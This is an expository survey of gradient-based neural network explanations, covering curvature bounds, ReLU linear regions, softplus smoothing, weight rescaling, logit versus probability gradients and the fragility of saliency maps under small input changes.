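Normalised curvature is the size of the Hessian divided by the size of the gradient, with a small constant added to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. The size of the gradient is its length, and the size of the Hessian is the fastest rate at which the gradient changes in any direction. Multiplying a function by ten multiplies both by ten, so the ratio stays the same. The product function has a Hessian of size 1 everywhere, but its gradient has length 3.6 at (3, 2) and 0.36 at (0.3, 0.2). The normalised curvature is therefore 0.28 at the first point and 2.8 at the second, so the same step changes the explanation ten times as much at the second point, relative to the gradient's size.

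If the Hessian is roughly constant over the step, the error divided by the size of the gradient is at most half the normalised curvature times r². (The formula in the paper's main text has r instead of r², but the proof in its appendix has the square.)

Srinivas and colleagues also bound how far the gradient itself can move. Let δ be the highest normalised curvature anywhere within a distance r of the input. Then

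change in gradient / size of gradient at x ≤ rδ × exp(rδ)

The bound multiplies rδ by exp(rδ) because the gradient can grow along the way, and a longer gradient allows a larger Hessian at the same normalised curvature δ. The logarithm of the gradient's length can rise by at most δ per unit of distance, so over a distance r the length can grow by a factor of at most exp(rδ). With δ = 2, a step of 0.1 can change the gradient by at most 24% of its original length, but a step of 0.5 can change it by up to 272%. These limits apply to the gradient as a whole, so even within the 24% limit, two features with similar slopes could swap ranks.

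### ReLU networks are exact within each piece

The bounds above assume a smooth function, but the Hessian of a ReLU network's logits is zero wherever it exists. Each ReLU is on or off for a given input, and as long as none switches, the network only multiplies by fixed weights and adds constants. *Robustness Verification of Polynomial Neural Networks* (2026) calls the set of inputs with the same on-off pattern an activation region. *Towards Robust, Locally Linear Deep Networks* (Lee, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, 2019) shows that each region is a convex polyhedron, a flat-sided shape that contains the straight line between any two of its points.

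Within a region, the local linear approximation has no error. All the error comes from crossing borders. Suppose a step of length r crosses borders at distances s₁, s₂, … from the start, and the slope along the step jumps by J₁, J₂, … at those borders. Then

error = J₁(r − s₁) + J₂(r − s₂) + …

For the one-ReLU network 1 − ReLU(1 − x), moving from x = 2 to x = 0 crosses a border at a distance of 1. The slope in the direction of travel jumps there from 0 to −1 and stays at −1 for the remaining distance of 1. The true output at x = 0 is therefore 0, while the linear approximation from x = 2 predicts 1, an error of −1. Jumps in opposite directions can cancel, so crossing many borders does not always produce a large error.

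Chu, Hu and colleagues (2018) introduce OpenBox in *Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks*. OpenBox multiplies out the weights for an input's pattern of active units and reports the resulting linear classifier as an exact explanation of the network at that input. They call the explanations consistent because all inputs in the same region get the same one. This consistency is more useful the more often two inputs share a region.

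### How large are the pieces?

*On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks* (2024) notes that the maximum number of linear regions in a network typically grows exponentially with the number of layers. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks*, prove that typical networks have far fewer before training. With random weights, the average number of regions along a line grows only in proportion to the number of neurons, and the average distance to the nearest region border is at least a constant divided by the number of neurons.

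They then trained fully connected networks on MNIST, a dataset of 784-pixel images of handwritten digits. Throughout training, the average distance to the nearest border stayed roughly between 0.4/n and 1.5/n, where n is the number of neurons. For a network with three hidden layers of 64 neurons, that is between 0.002 and 0.008. The average rose early in training and then fell, as *Bounding The Number of Linear Regions in Local Area for Neural Networks* (2020) also reports. A line through the all-zero image and a training digit crossed about as many regions as the network had neurons. Integrated Gradients follows part of such a line when its baseline is the all-zero image.

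Lee and colleagues measured how far individual inputs are from the nearest border. For each ReLU, they divided the absolute value of its input by the length of that value's gradient with respect to the network's input. The smallest result is the distance. For example, the function min(x₁, x₂) equals x₁ − ReLU(x₁ − x₂). At (1, 3), the ReLU's input is −2 and its gradient is (1, −1), which has length √2, so the nearest border is 2/√2 ≈ 1.41 away.

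In a four-layer network that classified MNIST digits with 98% accuracy, the median distance from a test image to the edge of its region was 0.0006, and the largest among the 10,000 images was 0.0091. These distances are measured in the direction in which the edge is closest, which usually means changing many pixels at once. If only one pixel changes, half the images stay in their region for any change up to 0.0053, which is slightly more than one of the 256 brightness levels in a standard image file when brightness is scaled from 0 to 1. No two test images shared a region or a gradient, so OpenBox's guarantee that inputs in the same region share an explanation would not have applied to any pair of them.

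*Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions* (2018) also found the regions of normally trained networks too small to support meaningful guarantees. However, the exact measurements come from small networks. Lee and colleagues also studied an 18-layer image network with about 270,000 input values, but finding the exact distance would have taken too much computation, so they sampled how the gradient changed nearby.

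Removing a feature, or adding the noise that SmoothGrad recommends, moves an image much further than 0.0006. The fact that a linear explanation is exact within its region is therefore little reason to trust it for such changes. It may still be accurate for them if neighbouring regions have similar slopes, because the error depends on how much the slopes change at the borders as well as on how small the regions are.

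### Softplus turns a kink into curvature

To apply the tools for smooth functions to a ReLU network, researchers often replace each ReLU with a softplus:

softplus(x) = (1/β) × ln(1 + exp(βx))

The number β sets the sharpness. The slope of softplus rises from 0 to 1, like that of ReLU, but gradually. A larger β squeezes the same rise into a smaller interval:

| β | Output at x = 0 (ReLU gives 0) | Highest second derivative | Distance over which the slope rises from 0.1 to 0.9 |
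|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.25 | 4.4 |
| 10 | 0.069 | 2.5 | 0.44 |
| 100 | 0.0069 | 25 | 0.044 |

As β grows, softplus approaches ReLU, and the maximum second derivative of softplus, β/4, grows without limit. Srinivas and colleagues show that the normalised curvature of softplus is β times (1 − slope), so it never exceeds β.

When a function's slope changes sharply over a short distance, adding a second-order term improves the linear approximation only for steps that are short compared with that distance. For softplus with β = 100, the linear approximation at x = 0 predicts an output of 0.51 at x = 1, while the true output is 1.00. Adding the second-order term changes the prediction to 13.01. For a step of 0.01, the same term cuts the error from 0.0012 to 0.00005.

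This matters for any reported curvature of a ReLU-like network. Srinivas and colleagues measured an average normalised curvature of about 271 for a ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, on test images from CIFAR-100 (small colour photographs in 100 classes). They explained the loss, a score of how badly the prediction fits the correct label, and imitated ReLU using softplus with β = 1,000, so a different β could have given a different figure. If the Hessian stayed constant, a curvature of 271 would allow the gradient to change by its entire length within a distance of 0.0037. On a scale from 0 to 1, this is about one brightness level in one colour value of one pixel.

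The figure applies to the most curved direction, and most steps do less harm to the linear explanation. But when Srinivas and colleagues added random noise with lengths from 0.001 to 0.1, the gradients changed roughly as the simplified bound predicts, and networks with lower curvature had more stable gradients.

### Curvature along a surface of constant output

Explanation stability concerns whether inputs that get the same prediction also get similar attributions. In *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019) altered images so that their explanations changed drastically while the output stayed almost constant. They traced the effect to the shape of the surface of inputs that share the same output.

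With two features, this surface is a line, like a contour line on a map. Moving along the surface does not change the output, so the slope in every direction along it is zero, and the gradient must point at right angles to it. Dombrowski and colleagues divide the gradient by its length to get the unit normal n, an arrow of length 1. This keeps the relative importance of the features and discards only the overall scale. On a flat surface n is the same everywhere, but on a curved one its direction changes from point to point.

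The principal curvatures measure this turning. A surface in a space of d features has d − 1 of them, one for each of d − 1 directions at right angles to one another. A cylinder in ordinary space, for instance, has a curvature of zero along its length and 1/radius around it. Let λ be the principal curvature with the largest absolute value on the patch of surface under study. For a softplus network and two points p and q on that patch, Theorem 1 of the paper gives

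length of n(p) − n(q) ≤ |λ| × D ≤ β × C × D

where D is the length of the shortest route from p to q along the surface, and C is a constant that depends on the network's weights. The proof has four steps:

1. Bound the Hessian. The slope of softplus never exceeds 1, and its second derivative contains a factor of β. Applying the chain rule through all the layers shows that the Hessian is no larger than β times a constant computed from the sizes of the weights.
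2. Connect the Hessian to the surface. Differentiating n along the surface shows that the surface's curvature is, apart from its sign, the Hessian restricted to directions along the surface, divided by the length of the gradient.
3. Bound the largest principal curvature. The theorem assumes that the gradient's length is at least some positive number c on the patch. Dividing the bound from step 1 by c therefore gives |λ| ≤ βC.
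4. Add up the turning. Along the shortest route, n turns by at most |λ| per unit of distance, so over the whole route it changes by at most |λ| × D.

The principal curvatures are similar to normalised curvature, as step 2 shows. Both divide second derivatives by the size of the gradient, but the principal curvatures cover only movements that leave the output unchanged.

The distance D can be much greater than the straight-line distance, because the surface may fold back on itself. For example, if f = x₁² + 10,000x₂², the inputs with an output of 1 form an ellipse 2 units long and 0.02 wide. The points (0, 0.01) and (0, −0.01) lie on opposite sides of it, 0.02 apart in a straight line, but the route along the ellipse goes around one end and is about 2 units long. The gradients at these points are (0, 200) and (0, −200), so two almost identical inputs can have the same output but opposite explanations.

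The ellipse also shows how loose the theorem's bound can be. At its tips the curvature is 10,000, so the bound, |λ| × D, is about 20,000, although two arrows of length 1 can never differ by more than 2. A small bound guarantees that the gradient direction is stable, but the direction can also be stable when the bound is large. For a ReLU network, β is infinite, so the theorem gives no guarantee. The theorem is useful in practice because it suggests that a smaller β could make explanations harder to manipulate.

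### What second-order explanations add

If curvature causes the error, an obvious remedy is to include the Hessian H in the explanation. Singla, Wallace and colleagues tested this on image classifiers in *Understanding Impacts of High-Order Loss Approximations and Features in Deep Learning Interpretation* (2019). They looked for the step d that raises the loss most, with a penalty on the step's length, and used the size of each entry of d as the importance of the corresponding feature. The best step is parallel to the gradient when only the first-order term is used, but adding the second-order term ½dᵀHd can change its direction.

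Although the logits of a ReLU network have no curvature inside a region, the loss does, because the softmax that converts logits into probabilities is a curved function. Singla and colleagues derive its Hessian exactly:

H = W × (diag(p) − ppᵀ) × Wᵀ

Here p is the list of class probabilities, diag(p) is the diagonal matrix of those probabilities, and the columns of W are the gradients of the logits. The paper proves that when the predicted class has a probability close to 1 and there are many classes, the loss curves almost only along the gradient. The second-order term then makes the best step longer without changing its direction, so the two saliency maps look the same. The proof assumes that the other classes share the remaining probability equally. With two classes, the formula implies the same result at any confidence, because both the gradient and the Hessian depend only on the difference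 between the two logits' gradients.

On 1,000 ImageNet images, the first-order and second-order explanations of a ResNet-50 were nearly the same when the network was confident, but could differ considerably when it was not. Singla and colleagues conjecture that the second-order explanation is more faithful in the uncertain cases, but they did not test this and compared the explanations only by eye. The agreement on confident predictions shows that the softmax adds little there. Singla and colleagues' Hessian leaves out the gradient's jumps at the borders between regions, so the agreement doesn't show whether either explanation holds after a step that crosses several borders.

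Second derivatives can also be used to report interactions between features separately. Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2020), in *Explaining Explanations*, apply Integrated Gradients to its own output. The first pass gives each feature an attribution, and the second measures how much every feature contributed to that attribution. The result, Integrated Hessians, is a table with a number for each pair of features and one for each feature alone. The entries sum to the difference between the model's output at the input and its output at the baseline.

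Janizek and colleagues give the example of a network that computes exclusive or (XOR). Its output is high when exactly one of two features is on, and low when both or neither are. With a baseline of (0, 0), Integrated Gradients gives the inputs (0, 0) and (1, 1) identical attributions. Integrated Hessians distinguishes them because at (1, 1) it gives a negative interaction that cancels the two features' separate positive effects. The Hessian at the input alone would not show this interaction, since the network is saturated at all four inputs and its second derivatives there are zero. In a ReLU network, the Hessian would show no interactions anywhere, so Janizek and colleagues first replace ReLU with softplus, without retraining, and then average the Hessian over the path from the baseline to the input.

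They also compared two classifiers on the sentence "this movie was not bad". DistilBERT, a pretrained language model they had fine-tuned on film reviews, rated it positive, and the method assigned a positive interaction to "not" and "bad". A simpler network rated it negative and had mostly negative interactions, such as between "movie" and "bad". A list with one number per word could not directly show this difference in interactions.

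Janizek and colleagues trained a network on artificial data whose label was a sum of 20 pairwise interactions among 10 features, so the true interactions were known. They removed the interactions that each method ranked highest, retrained the network and measured how fast its error rose. Integrated Hessians ranked the important interactions higher than the Hessian at the input did. The paper is inconsistent about whether it also beat a much slower approximate method based on Shapley values.

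The division of credit between single features and pairs still depends on the method. For x₁ × x₂ at (3, 2), with a baseline of zero, Integrated Hessians splits the output of 6 into 1.5 for each feature individually and 3 for the pair (1.5 in each order). The product is zero whenever either feature is zero, so the 1.5 does not measure what a feature would contribute on its own.

The table also gives a pair the same number in either order. *Explaining Local, Global, And Higher-Order Interactions In Deep Learning* (2020) argues that direction can matter, because the meaning of a yield sign depends on a car but the meaning of the car does not depend on the sign. Its method extends Grad-CAM to second derivatives and, in principle, to interactions among three or more features. However, even a 32 × 32 colour image has 3,072 input values and more than 4.7 million pairs, far too many for a person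 to read without combining or discarding most of them.

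## How do the scale of the weights and the choice of output change an explanation?

A softplus unit bends more sharply when β is larger, but the weights around it matter too. Suppose a unit computes v × softplus(wx), where w is the weight on its input and v the weight on its output. At x = 0, where softplus has its highest second derivative, the chain rule gives

slope = vw/2

second derivative = vw²β/4

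normalised curvature = β|w|/2

Each differentiation adds a factor of w, so doubling w doubles the slope but quadruples the second derivative. The table uses β = 10. Its last column gives the step at which the error reaches 10% of the change that the linear approximation predicts.

| w | v | Slope | Second derivative | Normalised curvature | Step with 10% error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 5 | 0.04 |
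| 2 | 1 | 1 | 10 | 10 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 0.04 |

Doubling w squeezes the graph horizontally, so whatever happened within 0.04 of the bend now happens within 0.02. Doubling v only stretches the graph vertically. The units in the last two rows have the same slope, and therefore the same gradient explanation, but the approximation holds over twice the distance for one of them.

If the unit has several inputs, doubling v leaves their ranking unchanged. In a network with many units, the ranking is guaranteed to stay the same only if all the output weights double together, because doubling only one gives that unit's slopes more influence on the total.

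Srinivas and colleagues break normalised curvature down by layer. For a chain of one-dimensional functions, it is at most the sum, over all layers, of each layer's normalised curvature times the slopes of all earlier layers. (The paper's formula also multiplies by the layer's own slope, which does not follow from the chain rule.) The slopes of later layers cancel because they multiply the first and second derivatives equally.

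### A bound from the weights of every layer

Dombrowski, Anders and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, bound the Hessian of a fully connected network by the sizes of its weights. Let A, B and C be the norms of the weights in the three layers of a softplus network, where a layer's norm is the square root of the sum of its squared weights. Then

size of the Hessian ≤ (β/4) × (A²BC + A²B²C + A²B²C²)

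The bound has one term for the bend in each layer's softplus, including the one on the last layer here. A second derivative involves two changes to the input, and both pass through the earlier layers before reaching the bend. Each term therefore contains the squared norm of every layer up to and including the one that bends, and the unsquared norms of the later layers. For a single unit with v = 1, the bound is w²β/4, which equals the second derivative at the bend.

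Doubling every weight multiplies the three terms of the bound by 16, 32 and 64. This is because softplus with sharpness β, applied to 2z, equals twice softplus with sharpness 2β, applied to z. So in a network without biases, doubling every weight is equivalent to multiplying β by 2 in the first layer, 4 in the second and 8 in the third, and then multiplying the output by 8, which gives the factors 8 × 2, 8 × 4 and 8 × 8. Only the sharper units shorten the range over which the linear approximation is accurate.

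The same identity means that rescaling the weights can offset a change in β. Dombrowski and colleagues show that a softplus network with β = 10 and a linear last layer computes exactly the same function as one with β = 1, first-layer weights ten times as large, last-layer weights a tenth as large, and suitably adjusted biases. A value of β is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the scale of the weights. However, when they trained small image classifiers from scratch with different values of β, the weight norms stayed similar, so training did not offset the change in β by rescaling the weights.

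Weight norms alone are a poor guide to the size of the Hessian. Two of those classifiers, with β = 10 and β = 0.5, had weight norms of 30.0 and 28.8 and similar accuracy (85.6% and 84.5%), but their Hessians had sizes of 504 and 39. This is compatible with the bound, which is proportional to β. Hu and Balestriero (2025), in *Curvature Tuning*, vary the curvature while keeping a trained network's weights fixed. They replace its ReLUs with an adjustable smooth function that ranges from the original ReLU to a linear function, which makes the whole network linear and its Hessian zero.

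The bound guarantees low curvature when the weights are small and β is moderate, which is why Dombrowski and colleagues recommend weight decay, a penalty on large weights during training. A network with large weights can also have low curvature.

### Different weights, same function

ReLU networks provide a sharper test of weight norms, because multiplying a ReLU's input by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number. For example,

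2 × ReLU(3x + 1) = 0.2 × ReLU(30x + 10)

for every x. Lebeurrier, Vayer and Gribonval (2026), in *Path-conditioned training*, state the general rule: multiply a neuron's incoming weights and bias by any positive λ, divide its outgoing weights by λ, and the network still computes the same function. The rule also works for whole layers. As *Rényi Sharpness* (2025) notes, the layers can be scaled by any positive factors whose product is one, although a network with biases needs matching changes to them.

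The rescaled network computes the same function, so its gradients with respect to the input, the borders between its linear regions and the error of every linear approximation stay the same. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (2017) points out that every such network has infinitely many equivalents. The gradients with respect to the weights do change, so equivalent networks can develop differently if training continues. *Path-SGD* (2015) showed that ordinary gradient descent depends on the scaling. Lebeurrier and colleagues used this by rescaling a network before training, and reached the same accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, in 1.5 times fewer passes through the data.

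The softplus bound is infinite for a ReLU network, but Dombrowski and colleagues also derive a version for ReLUs, in which the gradient changes by at most the product of the layer norms, ABC, each time a step crosses a border. Scaling one whole layer up by 10 and the next down by 10 leaves this product unchanged, but scaling a single neuron changes it.

If two hidden neurons each have an incoming weight vector of length 1 and an outgoing weight of 1, both layers have a norm of √2, and the product of the norms is 2. Multiplying the first neuron's incoming weights by 10 and dividing its outgoing weight by 10 changes the norms to √101 and √1.01, which raises their product to 10.1. The gradient still changes by exactly 1 when either neuron switches. Increasing the scaling factor λ beyond 10 would raise the bound without limit.

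Gonon, Brisebarre and colleagues (2024), in *A rescaling-invariant Lipschitz bound based on path-metrics for modern ReLU network parameterizations*, find the same weakness in the related problem of bounding how much the output changes when the weights change. They instead multiply the weights along each path through the network. The example multiplies the first neuron's incoming weights by 10 and divides its outgoing weights by 10, so the path products stay the same.

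Path products are also a natural measure of scale for explanations. In a ReLU network, the slope for a feature is the sum of the products of the weights along all paths from that feature that pass only through active neurons. Lebeurrier and colleagues put the number of paths in a ResNet-18 at about 10⁵³, but Gonon and colleagues can compute the sum of the products' absolute values in one forward pass.

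The two networks no longer compute the same function if someone replaces their ReLUs with softplus to measure curvature. With β = 1, the second formula in the example above becomes 0.2 × softplus(30x + 10). This equals 2 × softplus(3x + 1) with β = 10, so the second network bends ten times as sharply as the first. A curvature measured this way therefore depends on how scale is divided between layers, which is arbitrary.

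### Logits, probabilities and log-probabilities

The effect of weight scale on an explanation depends on which output is being explained. In a three-layer ReLU network without biases, doubling every weight multiplies all the logits by 8. This keeps the ranking of the features for each logit the same but changes the probabilities. With two classes, if one logit is 1 higher than the other, doubling the weights increases the difference to 8 and raises the leading class's probability from 0.73 to 0.9997.

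Let g₁, g₂, … be the gradients of the logits and p₁, p₂, … the class probabilities. Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, work out how the gradients for a class t are related:

gradient of the logit = gₜ

gradient of the log-probability = gₜ − (p₁g₁ + p₂g₂ + …)

gradient of the probability = pₜ × [gₜ − (p₁g₁ + p₂g₂ + …)]

Suppose a classifier has two logits, 2x₁ + 3x₂ for "cat" and x₁ + 3x₂ for "dog". The probability of "cat" is 0.5 at x₁ = 0 and 0.993 at x₁ = 5, whatever x₂ is.

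| Output explained | Gradient at x₁ = 0 | Gradient at x₁ = 5 | Predicted change if x₁ goes from 5 to 0 | True change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit of "cat" | (2, 3) | (2, 3) | −10 | −10 |
| Logit of "cat" minus logit of "dog" | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | −5 | −5 |
| Probability of "cat" | (0.25, 0) | (0.0066, 0) | −0.03 | −0.49 |
| Log-probability of "cat" | (0.5, 0) | (0.0067, 0) | −0.03 | −0.69 |
| Log-probability of "dog" | (−0.5, 0) | (−0.993, 0) | +4.97 | +4.31 |

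In an explanation of the cat logit, x₂ ranks first, although it raises both logits equally and so has no effect on the classification. The probability correctly has zero slope in x₂, but near saturation its slope in x₁ is also almost zero. A linear approximation of the probability there misses nearly all of the effect of setting x₁ to zero, even though the logits are exactly linear.

Switching to the log-probability of the winning class doesn't cure this, because that slope also shrinks as the probability approaches 1. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, warn that noise from training can easily dominate such small gradients. (They discuss the gradient of the loss, which for the correct class is the log-probability's gradient with the sign reversed.)

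At any given input, the probability gradient is the log-probability gradient times pₜ, so the two rank the features identically. Lerma and Lucas saw little difference between the two outputs in an example with Grad-CAM, which uses gradients at one input. They did see a difference with a variant that combines gradients from several inputs, as expected, because pₜ varies between those inputs.

They recommend logits for methods that suffer from vanishing gradients, such as Grad-CAM, and probabilities for Integrated Gradients and similar methods, whose path includes inputs where the probability is still changing. This is sensible numerically, but switching to the logit also changes what is being explained, as it does for x₂ in the example.

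Users may explain a logit instead of a probability without noticing. Wang and Wang (2022) point out in *Why Not Other Classes?* that classifiers in PyTorch, a widely used programming library, usually leave out the softmax. Explanation tools therefore often apply Integrated Gradients to a logit, although its inventors proposed it for the probability.

### Adding the same function to every logit

The problem with x₂ can grow without limit. Srinivas and Fleuret add an arbitrary function h(x) to every logit of a classifier. This multiplies the softmax's numerator and every term of its denominator by exp(h(x)), which cancels. The probabilities, the loss and the loss's gradient therefore stay the same at every input, but the gradient of each logit changes by the gradient of h.

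In the cat and dog example, let x₃ be a pixel in the corner of the image that neither logit uses. Adding 50x₃ to both logits changes the gradient of the cat logit from (2, 3, 0) to (2, 3, 50). Judged by this gradient, the corner pixel is now the most important feature, even though the classifier makes the same predictions. A suitable linear h can produce any gradient at a chosen input, and hence any saliency map.

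If h is linear, the change adds no curvature, so the linear approximation of the cat logit remains as accurate as before, and the logit's gradient remains as stable. Measuring accuracy and stability would therefore not reveal that the explanation no longer describes the classification.

Contributions are just as easy to alter. Wang and Wang consider a linear classifier and raise the weight of feature i by δ for every class. The predictions stay the same, but that feature's contribution to every logit changes by δxᵢ. Its attributions under Gradient × Input and Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline would change by the same amount.

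A single logit's gradient correctly gives the slopes of that logit, so Srinivas and Fleuret go too far in concluding that individual logits and their gradients are meaningless on their own. But people usually want to know why the network chose a class, and one logit's gradient does not explain that without the other logits. The saliency maps of Simonyan and colleagues and the standard form of Grad-CAM both use a single logit.

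The result shows that this is possible, but not how large the shared part is in networks that nobody has tampered with. *Understanding Invariance via Feedforward Inversion of Discriminatively Trained Classifiers* (2021) notes that training does not constrain a shift common to all the logits. In a network trained to resist adversarial changes, however, altering an image's brightness did shift the logits. So at least some of what moves a logit can be irrelevant to the choice between classes.

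Logit gradients often highlight the object in a photograph, which is puzzling if they could take any values. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that the logits also act as an implicit model of the data, in which exp(logit) is proportional to how likely an image is for a given class. The logit gradient would then show which changes make the image more typical of its class.

To test this, they trained versions of an image classifier whose implicit model fitted the data better or worse. They then took the pixels with the smallest gradients and replaced them with the image's mean value. Accuracy fell less when the gradients came from a version with a better fit, and fell most when they came from the version with a deliberately poor fit. Gradients from the better-fitting versions were even better than the ordinary classifier's own gradients at identifying pixels it didn't need. This supports the idea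 that logit gradients carry information about the images as well as about the particular classifier.

Gradients of the loss can also change greatly when the loss itself barely changes. Srinivas and Fleuret add a small, high-frequency sine wave, ε × sin(mx), to the loss. With ε = 0.001 and m = 10,000, the loss changes by at most 0.001, but its slope changes by up to 10. Unlike a linear shift of the logits, the sine wave has very high curvature, so the altered slope approximates the loss accurately only over a tiny step.

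### Comparing logits with each other

Subtracting one logit from another cancels any function added to both. In the example, the gradient of the cat logit minus the dog logit is (1, 0, 0) with or without the 50x₃ term, and it stays the same when the probability saturates. This gradient explains only why the network favors "cat" over "dog".

With more than two classes, someone has to decide what to compare the chosen class with. Wang and Wang propose a weighted contrast:

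weighted contrast = gₜ − (sum of αₛgₛ over the other classes s)

where αₛ = pₛ/(1 − pₜ) is the share of the remaining probability that belongs to class s. The weights sum to one, so a shared shift cancels. Substituting them into the formula for the probability gradient gives

gradient of the probability = pₜ(1 − pₜ) × weighted contrast

The weighted contrast therefore ranks features exactly as the probability gradient does, without the factor that vanishes at saturation.

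In one of their examples, a network shown a photograph of a black-footed albatross gave that species a probability of 0.22 and the northern fulmar 0.73. Grad-CAM highlighted the bird for both species. Blurring the pixels that Grad-CAM scored as negative for the albatross should have raised the albatross's probability, but lowered it to 0.01. When they chose the pixels with the contrastive version instead, the probability rose to 0.84.

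Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025), in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, repeated the experiments with their own code. They tested nine networks by changing images slightly in the direction of different gradients. Following the logit gradient raised the logit, while following the weighted contrast raised the probability and the accuracy. They consider this result unsurprising because the weighted contrast points in the same direction as the probability gradient.

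Subtracting the plain average of the other classes' gradients also cancels a shift shared by all classes, but it gave results similar to using the logit alone. An average over hundreds of classes gives little weight to the few that compete with the chosen one.

Eriksson and colleagues also tested Grad-CAM on bird photographs in which the second most likely species had a probability above 0.1. On average, the second species had a 0.29 share of the top two species' combined probability. Blurring everything except the regions that Grad-CAM scored as positive for the second species raised its share to 0.46. When the contrastive version of Grad-CAM was used to choose the regions, the share rose to 0.76.

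When the second species had a probability below 0.1, the contrast barely changed the positive regions. Eriksson and colleagues suggest that the many unlikely classes then largely cancel out, leaving little to subtract. If such a confident prediction is wrong, comparing the predicted class directly with the correct one can still be useful.

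## How much can a small change of input alter an explanation?

A change that nobody would notice can give an image a very different explanation without changing the network's prediction. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, call an explanation fragile if such a change exists. They altered each pixel value by at most 8, on a scale of 0 to 255, in 512 ImageNet photographs that SqueezeNet, a small image classifier, had labelled correctly. They explained every image with the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT, and compared the explanations from before and after the change using two scores, the rank correlation of all the pixels and the top-1,000 overlap, which is the share of the 1,000 highest-ranked pixels that stayed in the top 1,000.

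Input changes chosen to disrupt the explanation lowered both scores for all three methods. Every predicted label stayed the same, and the network's confidence barely changed. Integrated Gradients was the hardest to disrupt. In one example, the most important region moved from a truck to a cloud above it.

In 2019, Dombrowski and colleagues went further and chose the new map in advance. They paired random ImageNet images and altered one image in each pair until its explanation resembled the other's. They did this for 100 images with each of six methods: the plain gradient, Gradient × Input, Integrated Gradients, guided backpropagation, LRP and pattern attribution (a version of backpropagation that uses patterns learned from data). The network was VGG-16, another standard image classifier. The new maps closely matched their targets, no classification changed, and the median change in the network's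 output was on the order of 0.001. In one demonstration, the map displayed the words "this explanation was manipulated". They got comparable results with three other networks and with CIFAR-10 images.

All the class probabilities stayed almost the same, so a user who compared them before and after would notice nothing. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (2026) notes that fragility affects not only gradients but also attributions read from attention weights, which control how some networks combine parts of their input.

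### Random and worst-case changes

These experiments used the most damaging changes that a search could find. Random changes are more relevant to someone whose images merely contain camera noise. Ghorbani and colleagues tested these by randomly adding 8 to or subtracting 8 from each pixel. On average, the top-1,000 overlap fell below 30% for all three methods. Most of the top pixels therefore changed, but the maps kept some information about which pixels ranked highest, since two unrelated maps of 227 × 227 pixels would share only about 2% of their top 1,000. The overall shape of the maps did not change substantially, so under random noise the broad region that a map highlights is more dependable than its exact pixels.

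Ghorbani and colleagues also tested influence functions, which rank training examples rather than input features by their effect on a prediction. On 200 photographs of roses and sunflowers, random changes lowered the correlation between the old and new rankings to about 0.8. Changes of similar size chosen to alter the ranking left the two essentially uncorrelated, and on average only two of the five most influential examples stayed in the top five.

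Chosen changes do more damage partly because networks have so many input features. Suppose a unit adds up 10,000 features, each with a weight of 0.01, and each feature changes by 0.01. If all the changes push the sum the same way, it moves by 1. If their signs are random, they mostly cancel, and the sum typically moves by about 0.01. Even the largest movement in 50 random attempts would usually be only about 0.025. (In a network with just this one unit, the movement would rescale all the slopes equally and leave their ranking alone. With many units, the slopes can change by different factors.)

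Max-Sensitivity, a popular measure of explanation stability, is the largest change in an attribution over all inputs within a set distance. *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (2022) estimates it from 50 altered copies of each image, after scaling every attribution map to the same length so that methods that produce large values are not at a disadvantage. *FRInGe* (2026) uses ten random copies and acknowledges that the result approximates the worst case without bounding it. A good score from random copies is evidence of stability under noise, but little evidence of stability under deliberately chosen changes.

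### Changing how the input is encoded

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, changed the input in a way that makes no difference to the network's calculations. They added a constant m to every input and adjusted the first layer to cancel it. A first-layer unit that computed w·x + b now computes

w·(x + m) + (b − w·m) = w·x + b

so all later values, the predictions and the slopes stay the same. They trained a network on MNIST digits with pixel values from 0 (black) to 1 (white), then built a second network for the same digits with values from −1 to 0. Both were 98.3% accurate.

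The plain gradient and guided backpropagation gave identical maps for the two networks, but Gradient × Input did not. A white pixel in a digit is 1 in the first encoding and 0 in the second, so multiplying by the input erases its attribution there. The black background changes from 0 to −1 and can now receive attribution. SmoothGrad passed or failed depending on the method it averaged.

Whether the Integrated Gradients maps agreed depended on the baseline. They differed when the baseline was zero, because zero means black in one encoding and white in the other, but agreed when it was the darkest value in the data. Kindermans and colleagues then added a checkerboard pattern to the input instead of a single number, and the checkerboard appeared in the maps for every baseline they tried.

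They conclude that a reliable method must be unaffected by such shifts. But Integrated Gradients would pass even the checkerboard test if the user added the same pattern to the baseline, because (x + m) − (x′ + m) = x − x′ and the slopes along the path are unchanged. It fails when the user leaves the baseline's numbers as they were, because the shift has changed what those numbers represent. This can easily happen by accident, since people often shift data when preparing it. For example, if someone subtracts the average colour from all photographs, a baseline of zero no longer means black.

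### Do the scores measure the right kind of change?

Kamath, Mittal and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Robustness of Model Attributions*, compared Integrated Gradients explanations before and after adding random noise to images from several datasets. On MNIST, the top-100 overlap was 75% and the rank correlation was 0.53. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, the overlap was lower, at 54%, but the rank correlation was higher, at 0.68. Whether explanations look more stable on MNIST or Fashion-MNIST therefore depends on the score used.

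Kamath and colleagues mainly criticize the usual scores for penalizing harmless movements. If a map highlights a line one pixel wide and the line moves sideways by one pixel, the overlap drops to zero, although the two maps look almost the same. They therefore also count a top pixel as preserved if it lies within a few pixels of a top pixel in the other map. In a further version, they first select the top pixels so that not all of them come from one small area. The table shows the average results for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet under random noise.

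| Method | Exact top-1,000 overlap | Within 3 pixels | Within 3 pixels, spread out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 38% | 79% | 83% |
| Integrated Gradients | 26% | 71% | 84% |
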